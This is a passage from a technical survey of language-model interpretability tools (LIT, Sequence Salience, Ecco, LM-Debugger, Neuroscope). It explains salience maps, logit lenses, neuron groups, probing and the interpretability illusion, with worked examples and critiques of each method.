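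| Token | Vector x | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient-dot-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| dull | (1, −2) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

"Superb" and "dull" have the same gradient norm, and only the second measure shows that "superb" raises the score while "dull" lowers it. Wexler and Tenney used LIT's salience maps on a review that a classifier had misjudged, and found that "laughable" seemed to push the score toward positive.

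A third method, LIME, uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. It deletes or masks words at random, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the words that remain. Each word's weight in the formula is its salience. LIME is slow because it has to run the model many times, and its results can be noisy for long texts.

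### Changing the input and comparing models

Salience is an estimate, and LIT lets users check it by editing the text and running the model again. Researchers call the altered example a counterfactual. Users can write one by hand or have LIT produce many by replacing words, translating a text into another language and back, or searching for small changes that fool the model. The new examples go into a staging area first, where the user can correct their labels. For instance, if LIT replaces "great" with "terrible" in a positive review, the label "positive" is probably wrong.

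LIT can also duplicate its panels to compare two examples or two models side by side. With two models, the confusion matrix shows how often they agree, and clicking a cell where they disagree selects those examples. In one such example from the 2020 paper, one sentiment classifier was right and the other wrong, but gradient-based salience heatmaps highlighted the same words for both, so they did not explain why the answers differed.

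### How the panels fit different models

A translation model and a sentiment classifier need different displays. LIT handles this with a "spec", a short declaration of the kinds of data that a dataset contains and a model accepts and returns. Tenney and colleagues illustrate it with textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis):

| Declared by | Field | Type |
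|---|---|---|
| Dataset | premise | text |
| Dataset | hypothesis | text |
| Dataset | label | one of several classes |
| Model, as input | premise, hypothesis | text |
| Model, as output | probas | a probability for each class, to compare with "label" |

Suppose the classes are entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the model returns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The metrics component looks for a field that contains class probabilities, finds "probas", and takes the most probable class, "contradiction", as the model's prediction. The declaration also links "probas" to "label", so the component can compare the prediction with the correct label without anyone writing scoring code for this particular model.

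Other panels work the same way. The projector appears if the model's spec lists embeddings, and the attention panel appears if it lists attention weights. A developer can begin with a model that returns only probabilities and add more outputs later. The developer has to write the function that runs the model and returns these outputs, including any gradients, because LIT doesn't extract them itself.

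### Negation in film reviews

The paper's first case study tests whether a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews can handle negation. Tenney and colleagues searched the data table for "not" and found 56 examples. The metrics panel showed that the model had classified all of them correctly.

They then opened one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, while keeping "not" and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive.

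The perfect score alone is weak evidence, because a model that treated "not" as a negative word would also do well if most of the 56 reviews were negative. Even if the 56 were a random sample of such reviews, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 5 percent. The edits are more informative, because a model that merely counted negative words should have classified "not the worst" as negative. BERT therefore took account of how the words combine in this sentence, but one sentence can't establish that it does so in general. A user could make the same two edits to all 56 reviews and count how often the prediction moves in the right direction, then repeat the test with "never" and "hardly".

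### Pronouns and occupations

The second case study tests for gender bias in a coreference model, which predicts whom a pronoun refers to. It uses Winogender, a set of test sentences from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). In one sentence, "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", the pronoun refers to the customer, and changing "he" to "she" doesn't change that.

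Rudinger and colleagues wrote two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. In one the pronoun refers to the worker, and in the other it refers to a second person mentioned in the sentence. They filled in each template with two descriptions of the second person ("the customer" or "someone") and three pronouns, making 720 sentences. They checked their intended answers with crowdworkers, whose majority vote agreed on 718.

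Tenney and colleagues used the scalar plot to select occupations in which fewer than 25 percent of American workers are women. They then split the metrics by pronoun and correct answer. When the correct answer was the worker, the model resolved 83 percent of male pronouns correctly but only 37.5 percent of female ones. PAIR's *Gender Bias in Coreference*, an online tutorial on the same case, gives these figures as 91 and 37 percent and reports an overall accuracy of about 63 percent.

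The sentences are otherwise the same, so the pronoun must be responsible for the difference. This comparison is better controlled than most that an interface offers. But the group is small, because each occupation supplies only two sentences per pronoun in which the worker is the answer, and the selection includes only some of the 60 occupations. The paper's percentages would fit, for example, 20 and 9 correct answers out of 24.

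The result also doesn't show whether the model has learned stereotypes about particular jobs or prefers to link "he" to the worker in any job. Rudinger and colleagues found this general preference in all three older systems they tested. The most modern of them chose the worker for 87 percent of male pronouns and 80 percent of female ones. A LIT user could tell the two explanations apart by selecting occupations in which most workers are women. If stereotypes about jobs are the cause, the gap should shrink or reverse for those jobs. However, Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences can reveal bias but can't prove its absence.

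### An error in a summary

In the third case study, the language model T5 summarized news articles. Tenney and colleagues plotted the summaries by ROUGE, a score based on how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, and picked one with a middling score. It contained the phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". Another panel showed that the model had given "by" a probability of 28.7 percent.

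To find out where the phrase came from, Tenney and colleagues searched the training data for the 25 passages whose vectors inside T5 were most similar. These contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They thought this suggested a strong tendency toward the mistaken phrase.

The search finds similar passages, though, and these may not have caused the error. A summary about a cricket captain would probably retrieve passages about captains even if it had no errors. A first check would be to count the same words in the passages retrieved for correct cricket summaries. A more direct check would be to retrain T5 without the 25 passages and see whether the phrase persists, but that would take a lot of computation and LIT can't do it. Koh and Liang's method, which Building Blocks had suggested including in an interface, estimates the influence of training examples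 and so addresses this question more directly than similarity does.

### Limits

In 2020, LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once. PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* now gives a comfortable range of 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the server and the user's computer. The model must process every example before the page can show its predictions, so large models take a long time to load. LIT can also display stored predictions without running a model, but then counterfactuals and LIME aren't available.

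Tenney and colleagues described LIT as an evaluation tool that isn't directly useful for monitoring a model during training. They also chose not to integrate LIT closely with any one software framework so that it would work with all of them. Methods that manipulate parts of the model therefore require extra code. One such method is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path between two inputs.

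The built-in panels let users change the text but not the activations. In the film review, deleting "not" showed that the prediction depended on that word. A researcher would need another tool to learn which heads or neurons carried the information.

### Sequence Salience: finding faults in prompts

Wang (2022), in *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*, announced in December 2022 that the L in LIT would now stand for "Learning" rather than "Language", because the tool also supported images and tables. Version 1.1 made a larger change, adding a panel for prompts to generative models. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes how the panel works.

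The user selects part of the model's reply, such as a sentence, and the panel colours the preceding text by its estimated influence on that part. The program calculates how improbable the model finds the selected tokens, then takes the gradient of that quantity with respect to the vector of each earlier token. With the gradient norm as the measure, the score of a longer segment is

salience of segment S = Σᵢ ‖∂L/∂xᵢ‖, for all tokens i in S

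where L is the sum of −log p over the selected tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each one. Users can switch between words, sentences and paragraphs, which makes prompts of hundreds or thousands of tokens readable. They can also enter a reply the model didn't write and see which parts of the prompt would favour it. Adding up scores benefits long segments. Twenty tokens with 0.1 each outscore two tokens with 0.8 each, although Tenney and colleagues didn't find this to be a major problem in the cases they tried.

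In the main example, a developer uses a prompt with worked examples to get dish recommendations from a model in Gemma, a Google family with public weights. For a customer who can't eat eggs, the model describes quiche Lorraine as containing eggs but calls it "worth trying". The heatmap highlights a line in one worked example where onion soup is described as containing onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway. The developer corrects that recommendation and runs the prompt again.

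PAIR's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* reports that Gemma then gave a suitable answer, while the heatmap looked largely the same as before. In another of the tutorial's tests, Gemma had to subtract $105 from $1,000 and answered $995. Removing some calculation notes from the prompt concentrated the salience on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong. Changes in a heatmap therefore don't always match changes in behaviour. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most salience methods don't causally predict what a model will do, and recommend them as a guide to what is likely to matter. The developer in the restaurant case used the heatmap this way, to decide where to look, and got the evidence from the edit.

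The method needs the model's gradients, so developers can't use it with a commercial service that only takes in text and returns a reply. It also examines one prompt at a time. PAIR's tutorial lists analyzing salience over many examples as a subject for further research, although LIT's original strength was comparing many examples.

Version 1.3, released on October 22, 2024 according to SourceForge (2024), made LIT easier to run on Google's cloud service. The *lit-nlp* page in the package catalogue ecosyste.ms lists 1.3.1, now almost two years old, as the latest release and reports 6,641 downloads in a month. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* still recommends the tool to developers who work with Gemma, and PAIR's code page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes it as under active development by a small team.

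## Ecco: neuron groups and layer-by-layer predictions in a notebook (2021)

The Language Interpretability Tool can show a model's internal vectors only after a developer writes code to extract them. Ecco, a Python library by Jay Alammar, extracts them automatically from several public language models. It runs inside a Jupyter notebook, where the user types code in one cell and an interactive picture appears underneath. According to Ecco's *Language Model* page, three lines of code are enough to load a model and have it continue a text.

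*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) describes three main views. One colours the words that influenced each generated token, another tracks how candidate tokens rank after each layer, and a third sorts neurons into groups. The colouring resembles LIT's salience maps, and the neuron groups come from "The Building Blocks of Interpretability".

### Saliency for each generated token

A language model makes a new prediction for every token it generates, so Ecco calculates a salience map for each one, whereas a single map can explain a film-review classifier's one answer per text. When the user hovers over a generated token, the tokens before it darken according to their estimated importance.

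In the 2020 article *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, Alammar had GPT-2 XL complete "William Shakespeare was born in the year". The model produced the correct year, 1564, as two tokens, "15" and "64". For "15", Shakespeare's name accounted for 53 percent of the importance, "year" for 22 percent and "born" for 14 percent. For "64", the name accounted for 60 percent, followed by "15", which the model had just generated.

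The score for the token at position i is

saliencyᵢ = ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂y/∂xᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is the token's vector at the model's input, y is the score of the generated token before the softmax, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The bars stand for the length of the resulting vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ecco divides this length by the sum of the lengths for all tokens to get each token's percentage.

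LIT's gradient-dot-input adds up the same products, so it can be negative. In the invented film-review example, the products are (0.6, 0.4) for "superb" and (0.3, −0.8) for "dull". LIT's rule gives 1.0 and −0.5, while Ecco's gives 0.72 and 0.85, or 46 and 54 percent. Ecco's results make "dull" look more important than "superb" but don't show that it lowers the score. Alammar used the length because Atanasova and colleagues had found it worked better than alternatives such as averaging.

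Ecco also measures attribution from the input, whereas "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" measured it from hidden layers, partly because a single pixel means little. A word means more than a pixel, so starting at the input makes more sense for text. But the gradient then has to pass through every layer of the model, which makes the linear approximation less trustworthy. The attribution map also can't show what the model computed from the words in its hidden layers.

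Moving the saliency map to a hidden layer is harder in a transformer than in an image network. Hou and Castanon point out in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* that convolutional layers naturally keep saliency tied to a place in the picture, while transformer layers don't. After a few layers of attention, the vector at "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet" may contain information about the keys.

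People can also read too much into the colours. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users assumed that highlighted regions caused a prediction even though the model didn't rely on them. A simple check, as in LIT, is to edit the text and see whether the prediction changes. In an example on Ecco's project page, T5 classified a film review as negative, and changing "weakness" to "inclination" made the prediction positive.

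### What each layer would predict

A transformer normally turns a token's vector into predictions only after the last layer. Ecco's second view applies the same output step after every layer. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 as the logit lens, a logit being a token's score before the softmax. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula as

z = W h

where h is the vector after some layer, W is the matrix that the model uses to score its whole vocabulary, and z is the list of scores. The lens requires no training, because W is already part of the model.

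The user can list the top candidates after each layer, follow the rank of every token the model generated, or compare chosen tokens at one position. When DistilGPT-2, a small version of GPT-2 with six layers, continued "1, 2, 3", the commas reached the top rank in earlier layers than the numbers did. Alammar noted that a comma is the simpler pattern to continue.

*Finding the Words to Say* (Alammar, 2021) uses a test of grammar as its main example of comparing tokens. DistilGPT-2 receives "The keys to the cabinet", and the user compares "is" and "are" as the next token. The correct verb is "are", because it agrees with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". "Is" ranks higher after each of the first five layers, and "are" moves ahead only after the last layer.

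Alammar asked whether the last layer solves the problem alone or completes a computation that began earlier. The rankings can't settle this, as an invented example with three-number vectors shows. Suppose the matrix W scores "is" with (1, 1, 0) and "are" with (2, −1, 0), and an early layer has stored "the subject is plural" as a 3 in the third entry:

| | Vector h | Score of "is" | Score of "are" |
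|---|---|---|---|
| After the fifth layer | (1, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| Added by the last layer | (1, −1, 0) | | |
| After the last layer | (2, 0, 3) | 2 | 4 |

The last layer responds to the 3 by adding a vector that favours "are". The model has represented the plural subject for several layers, but the lens doesn't show this because W ignores the third entry.

The early preference for "is" may come from matching the verb to "cabinet", or from favouring "is" in most contexts. Alammar also gives the reversed phrase, "The key to the cabinets", which could separate these two explanations. The early layers should prefer "are" here if they match the verb to the nearest noun, and "is" if they favour it in most contexts.

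Some of the sudden change could also come from how Ecco makes the chart. The code on Ecco's *Output* page passes each layer's vector directly to the output matrix. GPT-2 normalizes its final vector before this step, which rescales the entries, so the last row may not be fully comparable with the others.

Activation patching would be a more direct test. A researcher could run the model on "The key to the cabinet", copy the vector at "cabinet" after the fourth layer, and insert it at the same place in the run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then preferred "is", the vector at "cabinet" must have carried information about the subject by that layer, although the rankings didn't show it. If the model's preference didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because later layers can still get the information from "keys".

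Researchers have since found the logit lens less reliable on other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the lens assumes intermediate vectors are in the format the output layer expects, which may not be true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of language models. The remedy proposed there, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

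z = W (A h + b)

The matrix A and the vector b translate that layer's format into the one W takes as input. But training a translator can introduce its own bias, which *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tests for. The paper also describes the ordinary logit lens's top predictions in early layers as hard to trust.

A more recent correction, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's vector affects the model's final vectors, averaged over a thousand prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens finds meaningful content in earlier layers than the logit lens does. But its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

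### Neuron groups as lines beside the text

In the counting example, the numbers rose to the top of the ranking at the fifth layer, so Alammar plotted the neuron activations in that layer. The plot was hard to interpret because the layer had 3,072 neurons, most of them inactive at any moment. He then used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which *Building Blocks* had used to reduce a photograph's activations to a few groups.

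In Ecco's table, tokens take the place of image positions. Every layer of a transformer has activations for the same tokens, so a user can factorize one layer or all of them together. For DistilGPT-2, the table for all layers has 18,432 neurons. NMF doesn't allow negative values, so the code on Ecco's *NMF* page sets GPT-2's slightly negative activations to zero. It also limits the number of groups to the number of tokens in the text.

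*Building Blocks* coloured regions of a photograph. Because text has an order, Ecco instead draws each group as a sparkline, a tiny line graph without axes, which shows where the group is active from the first token to the last. Hovering over the line colours the tokens in the text beside it.

The colour of a word in the prompt shows how strongly the group responded to that word, while the colour of a generated word shows how active the group was when the model produced it. The last word of the prompt and the first generated word always have the same value because both refer to the same step.

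With two groups, one matched the numbers in the counting text and the other matched the commas. The number group had 5,449 neurons and the comma group had 8,542, but 4,365 neurons belonged to both. The two lines don't show this overlap, which covers about four fifths of the number group. With five groups, the number group split into three, for the beginning, middle and end of the text. The number of groups, which the user chooses, affects what the neurons appear to do.

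Alammar's best-known example factorizes the first layer's response to a passage from Dostoyevsky's *Notes from Underground* into ten groups. One group seems to respond to pronouns such as "he" and "him", and others respond to commas, auxiliary verbs or the first token of the text. The user has to name each group by looking at the coloured words, whereas LM-Debugger, a 2022 tool, lists the output tokens that a neuron makes more likely.

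The passage refers to mankind as "man" and "he", so "pronouns" may be too broad a name for the group, which might respond only to words like "he" and "him". Ecco fits new groups to each text, so the user can't look for the same group in another passage. But the code can factorize several texts as one table, and adding a passage full of "she" and "we" would show whether a single group covers all these pronouns.

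Following Leavitt and Morcos (2020), Alammar likewise recommended using visualizations to build intuition and then forming hypotheses that a test could prove wrong.

### Probing BERT for parts of speech

The Ecco paper includes a study that measures grammatical information instead of visualizing it. To test whether BERT's feed-forward neurons contain this information, Alammar trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each token's part of speech from the neurons' activations. Earlier probing work had concentrated on hidden states, which are the tokens' vectors after each layer.

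He trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each kind of activation, using 67 percent of a set of 10,000 English tokens with part-of-speech labels. He tested the probes on the rest and averaged the results of five trials.

A probe can score well just by memorizing that "dog" is a noun. Alammar therefore added a control task, in which each word has a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing individual words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

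selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

The results below are percentages, with layers numbered from 0 and the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Input to the probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before the first layer | 87.6 | 81.5 | 6.1 |
| Layer 3, feed-forward activations | 84.7 | 50.1 | 34.6 |
| Layer 3, hidden states | 94.7 | 70.8 | 23.9 |
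| Layer 4, feed-forward activations | 94.2 | 75.3 | 18.9 |

In most layers, the feed-forward activations were nearly as informative as the hidden states. Layer 3 was an exception, with 84.7 percent for the activations and 94.7 percent for the hidden states. Alammar suggested that different feed-forward blocks may encode different parts of the grammatical information, which the model then combines. A simpler explanation for the hidden states' high score is that each block adds its output to a vector that already contains the results of earlier layers, so the hidden state can keep its grammatical information even if layer 3 adds none.

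The feed-forward score may also be low because the probe can't as easily use word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech. Accuracy on the control task's random labels was only 50.1 percent, so the feed-forward activations seem to carry less information about which word is present.

A successful probe shows that a classifier can recover a property from the activations, but the model's later layers may not use that information. To test whether they do, a researcher would have to remove the information from the activations and see whether BERT's predictions got worse. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that a linear classifier can't recover. Probing also works only for properties that someone has already labeled.

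### Who can use a notebook

A notebook gives users more freedom than a site like OpenAI Microscope. They can load a different model, enter their own text, and save the numbers behind a picture for a statistical test. Ecco's documentation links each view to a copy on Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser, so users don't have to install anything. Alammar's articles also contain finished examples that readers can explore without using any code.

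The documentation presents Ecco as an easy way for a general audience to start interacting with language models. A workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for thirteen philosophy graduate students suggests that notebooks can be difficult for such an audience. The students used a different notebook, which applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than DistilGPT-2. They had to read function definitions and chain Python commands even to answer simple questions. Ten of the thirteen had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display the lens's results.

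Nine of the ten students who finished still found potentially interesting behaviour with prompts of their own. One gave the model a list of pairs such as "king: queen", ending with "pilot", and saw "steward" rank highly in intermediate layers before the model settled on a different answer, but wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this. Another generated more graphs than there was time to look at. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens as a browser page that needs no code, but they had found that the students also struggled to design an experiment beyond a single prompt.

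## LM-Debugger and Neuroscope: browsing language-model neurons before machine-written labels (2022)

Two tools from 2022, LM-Debugger and Neuroscope, gave each feed-forward neuron of a language model a fixed entry that anyone could look up, whereas Ecco's neuron groups change with every text. An LM-Debugger entry lists the words that the neuron makes more likely when it fires, and a Neuroscope entry shows the passages that make it fire.

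### From a neuron to a list of words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, start from the arithmetic of the feed-forward block. Each neuron has one list of weights, k, that determines when it fires, and another, v, that determines what it adds to the token's vector. The block's output is the sum over all its neurons:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the block, f is a simple function and mᵢ is the neuron's activation. The paper calls vᵢ a value vector, which is different from the values in an attention head. Value vectors stay the same for every text, and only the activations change.

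The logit lens applies the model's output matrix W to a token's whole vector. LM-Debugger also applies it to a single neuron's value vector:

scores = W vᵢ

An invented neuron with v = (2, −1) and a vocabulary of four words shows the calculation:

| Word | Its row in W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | (3, 0) | 6 |
| tea | (2, −1) | 5 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1 |
| kilogram | (−1, 2) | −4 |

LM-Debugger would list "coffee" and "tea" for this neuron. If the neuron's activation on some text is 0.5, it adds 3 to the score of "coffee" and 0.5 to the score of "the". The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so the neuron multiplies the probability of "coffee" relative to "the" by e^2.5, or about 12.

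In GPT-2, an activation can only be slightly negative. Many newer models calculate each activation by multiplying two numbers, and the result can be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron lowers the scores of the words at the top of its list, so the list alone doesn't show which words it promotes.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of later layers, which can transform or cancel the vector the neuron adds. The list is therefore more reliable for neurons near the end of the model than for early ones.

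The lists for real neurons are less tidy than the invented one. One in GPT-2 contains "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", but also "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had measured how coherent such lists are. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for each of 120 neurons in the smallest GPT-2 and 160 in a model trained on Wikipedia. Any theme shared by at least four tokens counted as a concept. In GPT-2, 37 percent of the tokens belonged to a concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55 and 23 percent.

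The lists therefore contain real information, but nearly two thirds of the GPT-2 tokens fit no theme. Geva and colleagues thought the students had missed some concepts, because many tokens are rare words or fragments and the students saw them without context. The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each list. The test also supports showing neurons separately, since only 12 percent of the top tokens for a whole block's output belonged to a concept other than punctuation and common function words, compared with 37 percent for single neurons.

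### Tracing a prediction

A user of LM-Debugger enters text and gets a trace with one row per layer. Each row shows the model's top candidates for the next token before and after the feed-forward block, along with the ten neurons that contributed most. Each neuron is listed with its activation and an address, such as L17D4005 for neuron 4005 in layer 17. Clicking the address shows the neuron's word list, and the user can name the neuron.

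Geva and colleagues demonstrated the trace with "This book is for", which can continue with a purpose ("sale") or a person ("beginners"). In a 24-layer GPT-2, the top candidates up to layer 11 were mostly purposes. From layer 12 they shifted gradually toward the book's readers, and at layer 18 "sale" was no longer the top candidate. The neurons in the trace shifted similarly. One in layer 2 promoted "instance", two in layers 16 and 17 promoted "readers" and "preschool", and one in layer 20 promoted "people".

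Ecco would show the same change in the ranking without naming any neurons that might have caused it. But LM-Debugger covers only the feed-forward half of each layer, and its trace doesn't show how much each attention head contributed to the other half's changes. If "readers" rises because a head brought information from "book", the user sees the rise but not the head. *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) describes a later program that attributes changes to heads as well as neurons, and hides the components that contributed little to the prediction.

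### Searching for neurons and switching them on

LM-Debugger lets users search for neurons by keyword. Each neuron comes with a list of words, and the tool treats each list as a short document and searches them all with an ordinary text-search formula. Microscope's visitors could open any neuron's page, but they couldn't type "floppy ear" to find a picture of one. LM-Debugger also groups neurons whose value vectors point in similar directions, so a user who finds one useful neuron can go to its group. The group is shown as a sample of neurons and a cloud of their most common words.

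The user can then switch neurons on or off, as GANPaint's users could in an image generator. Switching a neuron off sets its activation to zero, and switching it on sets its activation to that of the strongest neuron in the layer. The setting applies to every token the model generates.

After "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top candidates were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two neurons with suitable lists, L10D3141 and L17D115. Switching on these two neurons, 0.002 percent of the model's total, changed the top candidates to "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

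This is a causal test of the word lists, because activating the neurons made the kind of words expected from their lists more likely. It doesn't show that the intervention corrected the model's assumptions about women's jobs. Holding the two neurons at a high level might also make "software" more likely in a sentence about dinner. Running the same intervention on unrelated sentences, and on "My husband is working as a", would show how specific the effect is.

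In a second demonstration, Geva and colleagues tried to control the tone of restaurant reviews. They searched for words such as "superb" and "terrible", then used the groups to collect five positive and six negative neurons. For each of four review openings, they switched on one set at a time and let GPT-2 write up to ten more tokens. GPT-2 continued "Service in this place is" with "a bit of a mess" when they left the model alone, and with "a waste of a bunch of crap" when they switched on the negative neurons.

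The paper presents all the examples as successes but reports no scores, and some of the results are weak. The breakfast opening already led to "had a great time" without any intervention. With the positive neurons turned on, another review became "good, good food, good staff, good people", which is positive but repetitive.

Geva and colleagues measured both the benefit and the cost of this kind of intervention in their study of the method behind the tool. They gave GPT-2 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and used an automatic scorer to rate the continuations. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

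| Change to GPT-2 | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen with the automatic scorer | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an existing method | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Blocking a list of banned words | 46.9% | Not given |

The hand-picked neurons, which took less than five minutes to find, promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". The researchers switched these on instead of switching off neurons that promoted toxic words because GPT-2's neurons seemed to work mainly by promoting words. When a word lost first place in the ranking, it was because other words had overtaken it. The ten strongest neurons had barely pushed it down, giving it an average score of 0.1.

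The hand-picked neurons reduced toxicity most but also raised perplexity most. An automatic scorer may also give a text a lower toxicity score because it contains more pleasant words, even if its meaning is still hostile. People would have to read the continuations to rule this out.

### Neuroscope: the passages that activate a neuron

A list of output words doesn't show when a neuron fires. The drinks neuron might respond to menus, to descriptions of thirst or to the word "drink" itself. Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope has a page for every feed-forward neuron in a set of language models, much like Microscope's pages for image networks. Each page shows the 20 passages on which the neuron fired most strongly.

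Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), in *DeepDecipher*, date the site to 2022 and give its coverage as 25 models. These include four versions of GPT-2, three models from the Pythia family and a range of small models, some of which use SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Each passage is 1,024 tokens long, and the passages come from the kind of text on which the model was trained:

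| Source of the passages | Tokens that each model processed |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText, a collection of web pages | 9 billion |
| The Pile, a mixed collection of texts | 2 billion |
| C4, another web collection, with Python code | 1.4 billion and 0.3 billion |

Neuroscope's pages are better suited than LM-Debugger's search to finding patterns that nobody would have thought to look for. For example, neuron 456 in a one-layer model fires on "the" after "love", apparently in comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. LM-Debugger's search helps users who already have a concept in mind.

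A reader can still easily label a neuron too broadly or too narrowly. If all 20 passages come from romance novels, the neuron may respond to romance or to fiction in general. The reader may also base the label on words after the highlighted token, which can't have affected the activation in a GPT-style model.

Neuroscope's pages don't let users enter new text or switch neurons on and off. Nanda published a tutorial for building a small interactive version, in which a user types text and sees how strongly one neuron fires on each token. The user can then delete words or replace them with synonyms and see whether the neuron still fires.

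Garde and colleagues' website, DeepDecipher, showed Neuroscope's passages alongside other data and added a search for neurons that respond to a given token. In one small model, searching for "apple" returned eight neurons. Five responded to the company, two to the fruit, and one was ambiguous. The developers said that the passages activating a neuron most strongly may not represent its general behaviour, and that they had done little usability testing.

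### The interpretability illusion

Before either tool was published, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading a neuron's strongest examples can be. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages selected for a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final vector at a marker that BERT places before the text. They treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave it the highest values.

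Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each text collection, although the model was the same. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to have a clear meaning. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

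To find out how common this was, the researchers gave people sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. Some sets were a neuron's top sentences, some were the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's vector space, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether its sentences were random. Two people judged each set:

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
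|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. One set of sentences can contain two patterns, so this average doesn't exactly measure how often the meaning changed, but it does show that a person who looked at only one collection would usually have missed a pattern. The result for random directions is as much of a problem for a catalogue of neurons, because it means that a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples doesn't show that the neuron is a special unit.

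Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in one country may all be fishing cottages, and those in another may all be farmhouses, because neighbouring houses tend to be alike, not because "north" stands for either kind of house.

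Some unusual sentences were also top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of questions filled 48 percent of all the top places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

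Still, the neurons carried some meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five equal bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four collections, though that is still far more than expected by chance.

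### What the illusion means for the two tools

Neuroscope is more exposed to this problem because it relies on top examples. A model run on 9 billion tokens processes about 8.8 million passages of 1,024 tokens, so the 20 passages shown on a page are roughly the top two per million. Taking passages from text like the model's training data helps, since that data shaped the neuron. But a neuron in a model trained on both web pages and Python could respond to one pattern in prose and another in code. If the code activates it more strongly, all 20 passages may be code.

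The study's percentages don't carry over directly to Neuroscope, though, because BERT's final vector is the output of a whole layer, while Neuroscope shows the hidden units of feed-forward blocks. These blocks apply a function to each hidden unit separately, which may encourage training to give single units a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at two earlier layers of BERT and believed the illusion also occurred there.

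LM-Debugger calculates its lists from the weights alone, so they don't depend on the collection of texts. People can still see themes that aren't there, as the 16 percent for random vectors suggests, and the top 30 tokens are the extreme end of a ranking of about 50,000. Checking a neuron with both LM-Debugger and Neuroscope is better than using either alone. If the passages that activate the neuron most strongly are full of encoded web addresses, the tokens it promotes should be plausible next pieces of such addresses. If they aren't, at least one of the two readings is incomplete, or the neuron works mainly through later layers.

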